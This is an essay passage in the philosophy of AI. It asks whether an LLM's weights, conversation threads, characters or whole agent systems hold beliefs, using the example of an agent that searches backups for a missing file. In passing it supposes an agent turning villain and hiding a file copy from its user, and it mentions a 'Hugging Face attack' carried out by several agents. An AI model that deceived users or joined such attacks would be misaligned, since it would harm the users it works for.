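A chat window shows one name and one column of text. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) lists what may lie behind them, including weights, short-lived computations, stored memories, hidden instructions, safety filters, search tools and the software that coordinates everything. The word "I" might refer to the model, the service, the session or a character. The paper uses the term "deictic laundering" for the mistake of moving from a role that speaks to a thing that has a mind. (Deictic words, such as "I" and "here", depend on the context for their reference.)

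The table asks two questions about each of four candidates.

| Candidate | Does it represent the file as missing? | Does it search for the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | No, because they are the same before and after the agent opens the folder | Only in the sense that the search uses them |
| One running conversation | The old one does after opening the folder, and the new one after reading the note | The new one does |
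| The character, a helpful assistant | It talks as if it does | Only if a character can do anything |
| The whole system of model, notes and tools | Yes, at least while the model is using the note | Yes |

The weights seem the wrong place to look for a belief about this particular file, since many other conversations may be using them at the same time. But they may store general information that the search depends on, such as the fact that companies usually keep backups. A note about a missing file wouldn't lead a system to check the backups without that information. A single thing that has all the beliefs behind the search therefore has to include both the weights and the note.

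The accounts of agency from earlier sections also favour different candidates. Butlin emphasises learning, which favours the weights, while Dung emphasises autonomy and efficacy, which favours the whole system.

### Beliefs written in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that the whole system has beliefs. They doubt that an LLM alone has stable enough desires to be an agent, and think that a "language agent", their name for a system that adds memory and plans to an LLM, is a much better candidate. They compare the LLM to the cerebral cortex, because it does most of the thinking but is only one part of the whole system.

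Their main example is the simulated town of Smallville, where each character has a "memory stream", a file of English sentences recording what it has observed. The LLM scores these memories for importance, selects the relevant ones, draws general conclusions about the character's values and relationships, and writes a plan for the day. One character's description included the goal of holding the Valentine's party. The character invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans.

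Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that, for such a system, to believe something is to have a sentence to that effect in its memory stream, and to desire something is to have a sentence that begins "You desire that". They then apply Jerry Fodor's three conditions for beliefs and desires: the states must have contents, such as claims that can be true or false; they must have causal powers; and everyday psychology must be largely true of them.

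The sentence "The file is missing" is true or false. It also affects what the agent does, since the agent would presumably have opened the red folder if the note had read "The file is in the red folder." People who need something they think is missing generally look for it or for a replacement, as the agent did. Fodor hypothesized that we think in an inner language. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that language agents satisfy this hypothesis too, and that their language of thought is English.

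Several other theories give the same result. Ruth Barcan Marcus held that to believe something is to be disposed, given one's needs and circumstances, to act as if it were so. For interpretationists, the party goal unifies many conversations that would otherwise seem unrelated. David Lewis identified beliefs with whatever states play the role that everyday psychology gives them, and the designers of language agents gave the sentences roughly that role. Two theories are less favourable to language agents. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks belief also involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a language agent without consciousness would be a borderline believer. Psychofunctionalists say a belief must play the role that scientists find beliefs playing in human minds, which may exclude language agents altogether.

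The argument depends mostly on Fodor's third condition. A shop's stock database contains entries that are true or false, and an entry of zero may cause the software to order more soap, but few people would say that the database has beliefs. The note about the file is different if the agent can use it for other purposes. If the user had wanted to confirm that the figures were deleted, the same note should have led the agent to report that the job was done. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents use their notes this flexibly, and the previous section gave examples of models that failed to act on their own written calculations.

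### Whose notes are they?

A sceptic might object that nothing both keeps the notes and understands them, since the surrounding program keeps them and only the model might understand them. This resembles Searle's argument about the man in the Chinese room. His critics' reply applies here too, because the sceptic has considered the program and the model separately but not the system they make up.

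A man with severe amnesia might write "The file is missing" in a notebook, forget it, read the note an hour later and start looking for a copy. Chalmers and Andy Clark have argued that a notebook like this can be part of its owner's mind, so that he believes what is written in it even when it is shut. Someone who rejects this can say that the man forms a new belief each time he reads the page. On either view, he acts on a belief when he starts looking. Similarly, if the notes aren't part of the agent, the new conversation may form its own belief by reading them. The objection therefore affects when the agent has the belief and where the belief is, but it doesn't show that the agent acts without one.

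A more serious problem with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal is that storing a sentence isn't the same as believing it. Someone may write "I want to get fit" in a diary every January and never exercise. A model may also use a claim in its input while representing it internally as false, as Sutradhar and Roger's original model seemed to do. To test whether an agent believes its notes, an experimenter could put the file back in the folder before the agent starts its search. An agent that treated the note as a record of the facts would correct it on seeing the file. If the agent kept looking for a copy instead, the note would be working more like an order than a belief.

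### The actor and the part

Murray Shanahan, who wrote *Talking About Large Language Models*, proposes thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. If it apologizes to a user, we can describe it as playing someone who is sorry and leave open whether anything feels regret. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he also considers a more complicated picture in which the LLM is a simulator that keeps many possible characters, or "simulacra", available at once. He has illustrated this with a guessing game in which a chatbot offers to think of an object and answers questions about it, but needn't have settled on one. If we rerun the step where it reveals the object, it may name a different one that fits all its earlier answers.

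Shanahan is wary of attributing beliefs to simple chatbots because they cannot check claims against the world. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says the need for caution gradually lessens as developers add vision and then actions such as fetching web pages and running code. A longer lifetime and a lasting memory might also narrow the gap between playing a character with desires and having desires. The agent that looks for the file has some of these features.

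But if the agent is playing a helpful assistant, we can ask whether the assistant acts on its beliefs or only the player does. When an actor playing a detective opens a drawer, the detective believes there is a gun inside, but the actor opens it because it's in the script. The actor's own beliefs about the play explain the movement, and the detective's belief is part of the story. The backup search has effects outside any story, but that doesn't show that the assistant is the one acting. When an undercover policewoman plays a drug buyer and hands over real money, the purchase also has real effects, yet the policewoman is the one who acts.

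We can tell the actor's beliefs from the detective's because the two can differ. An experimenter could try to create a similar difference in the agent by asking it to play a confused clerk who is certain that the file is in the red folder. Suppose the agent opens the red folder but, when asked to drop the role, says the file is missing. It would then seem to represent both where the file is and where the clerk thinks it is, and to have acted on the second. In the original case, the assistant's supposed belief matches the model's representation of the file, so we can't tell which of them explains the search just by watching it.

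Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give a reason for denying that characters have beliefs. They imagine a novelist who works out what each of her characters would do from that character's beliefs and desires. The characters' states seem to play the roles that beliefs and desires play, yet the characters don't really believe anything. A marionette could likewise behave in ways as complex as a person's without having beliefs. They suggest that a thing has no mental states if the explanation of each thing it does depends on someone else's mental states about that behaviour. For example, the puppeteer's thoughts about the marionette's arm explain why the arm goes up.

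If an LLM works out what a helpful assistant would do and produces that, the assistant is a kind of marionette, and the thoughts behind its behaviour belong to the LLM. Someone who thinks that LLMs have no mental states can't accept this explanation, so they need another reason to deny that the assistant has beliefs.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends "realism about characters". On this view, a character and its mind emerge as the user and the LLM each form a picture of the other, both to predict the other and to be predictable themselves, so it is a category error to look for the character's mind inside the LLM alone. The paper leaves open whether characters are conscious. At minimum, it claims that we can make sense of characters as having minds, and that it may be useful to treat them as if they had beliefs and desires that persist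 through a conversation.

The minimal claim is plausible, but we can also make sense of a novel's characters in this way. An online essay, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, points out that an LLM responds to what we tell it, whereas Frodo can't respond to a reader. This shows that something real is responding, but it might be whatever plays the character rather than the character itself. The idea of a mind that emerges between two partners also fits a long chat better than the backup search, where the user sends one request and then leaves the agent to work alone.

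### Chalmers on what we talk to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". By his definition, quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists would say that this makes it a believer, but Chalmers leaves that question open. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has some. But the term lets him ask *what* has the quasi-beliefs without first settling whether they are real beliefs.

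He considers four answers:

- **The model.** He rejects this because weights are only numbers, which do nothing until a computer uses them.
- **The hardware.** One set of processors handles many people's chats, and a single chat can move between processors without the user noticing.
- **A virtual instance**, a running copy of the model that different machines may implement at different times. But a company can switch models in the middle of a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same partner.
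- **A thread**, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. This is the answer he prefers.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that a conversation with an LLM involves any one lasting partner. Chalmers compares the partner to an online shopping cart, which we treat as a single cart even though computers around the world may implement it. The cart is virtual, but what we put in it affects what is delivered.

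The file search is a hard case for threads, because the new conversation receives only one sentence from the old one. Chalmers says the relation between one instance and the next is roughly a matter of memory. If one sentence is enough memory, the same quasi-agent found the folder empty and searched the backups; otherwise, one quasi-agent left a message for another. Chalmers compares such questions to the TV series *Severance*, in which office workers remember nothing of their outside lives while at work and nothing of work while at home. He leans towards the view that being the same person depends on psychological links such as memory. On that view, the two conversations may be neither clearly one agent nor clearly two. Either way, the new conversation has the note and does the searching, so we can ask whether it acts on a belief without deciding whether the same quasi-agent wrote the note.

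Congdon objects that a company could switch models at every token and probably still get coherent text. He concludes that threads, if they exist, exist only at the level of single tokens. But Chalmers's definition allows the model to change, as long as each instance passes on the conversation. And searching for a file takes many commands, so nothing that lasted for only one token could do it. If Congdon is right, we should probably say that nothing in the machine does the searching, which makes the search harder to understand.

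His other objection is that a model's quasi-beliefs "invert instantly" if a user tells it to play a villain, so he doubts that they are psychological states at all. A reader called Simon, commenting on an essay in the newsletter pauldfr, suggests that people talk of role-play because they look for one set of beliefs for a whole model, when they should ascribe beliefs to agents that roughly correspond to conversations. This deals with a model that is kind in one chat and cruel in another, but not with one that changes halfway through a chat. In that case it matters which beliefs change. If the agent became a villain during the search, it might decide to hide the copy from the user, but to do that it would still have to know that the original was missing and where the copy was. If beliefs like these survived the change of character, that would be evidence that a single agent was playing both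 characters.

### Systems and companies

List thinks that agency belongs to the whole AI system, not to the device that runs it. He is writing about free will, and says a phone couldn't acquire it just by running an app. Similarly, he attributes free will to a person rather than to the person's brain, although the brain helps make it possible. If a system does nothing between prompts, he thinks its agency may be dormant, like that of a hibernating animal. On this view, the agent that looked for the file still existed while the software was starting the new conversation.

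List compares AI systems with companies and other organised groups, which also consist of parts that aren't the agent. List accepts that suitably organised groups are agents, with people playing the role that electronic hardware plays in an AI system. Economists routinely explain a firm's behaviour by assuming that it wants to maximise profits and chooses accordingly. The philosopher Kendy Hess argues that companies respond to reasons of their own and aren't puppets controlled by others.

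Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a company's beliefs are a useful fiction, like a marionette's. When Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and she files them because of what she believes about Microsoft's action. A language agent passes their test as long as the LLM inside it is only like a cortex and has no beliefs of its own. But if the LLM itself believes that the agent should search the backups, the LLM is more like the lawyer and the agent more like Microsoft. An LLM is also more independent than a cortex, since it can hold a conversation without any notes or tools. So on this test, better evidence that LLMs have beliefs could weaken the case for ascribing beliefs to the systems built around them.

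### Many copies

Companies now often set many copies of a model to work on one task. Three copies with the same weights, for example, might have read different records and have to decide as a group whether to search an old backup for a file. The search is worth doing only if the file is missing *and* the backup is recent enough to contain it. List has written elsewhere about a voting puzzle that can arise in groups like this.

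| | Is the file missing? | Is the backup recent enough? | Should we search it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy B | Yes | No | No |
| Copy C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the copies vote on whether to search, the group doesn't search, but if they vote on the two factual questions and the software draws the conclusion, the group does search. It then acts on two claims even though only one copy accepts both, so the number of copies that favour a search doesn't explain what the group does.

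This group might even pass the marionette test, because the software could start the search automatically, without any copy having thought about searching. In a company, by contrast, someone usually has to carry out the decision and knows that she is doing so. But one vote doesn't make a group an agent, because an agent also needs aims that fit together from one decision to the next, as Shea requires.

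The vote is also evidence against treating the weights as the believer. Copy B thinks the file is missing and copy C thinks it isn't. If the weights had both beliefs, their beliefs would be contradictory, though neither copy's are. It makes more sense to count the copies as separate believers. In the Hugging Face attack, many agents took part but at least one refused. To the extent that they were running the same model, counting agents by their weights would mean that one agent both joined the attack and refused to.

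When copies of an AI system share notes, it is harder to say how many agents there are. Suppose copy A writes "The file is missing" in a file that every copy can read, and copy B reads it and searches for a replacement. Copy B could be like a woman who sees "no coffee" on her kitchen whiteboard and goes to the shop. She acts on her own belief, though her flatmate wrote the message, and we don't need to say that the flat believes anything. But she also has her own memories and plans, and could doubt the message because she knows that her flatmate often overlooks things. If the copies keep only the shared notes, and any copy can take over another's job halfway through, we have much less reason to call them separate agents. It may then be better to say that one system is searching for the file in several conversations at once.
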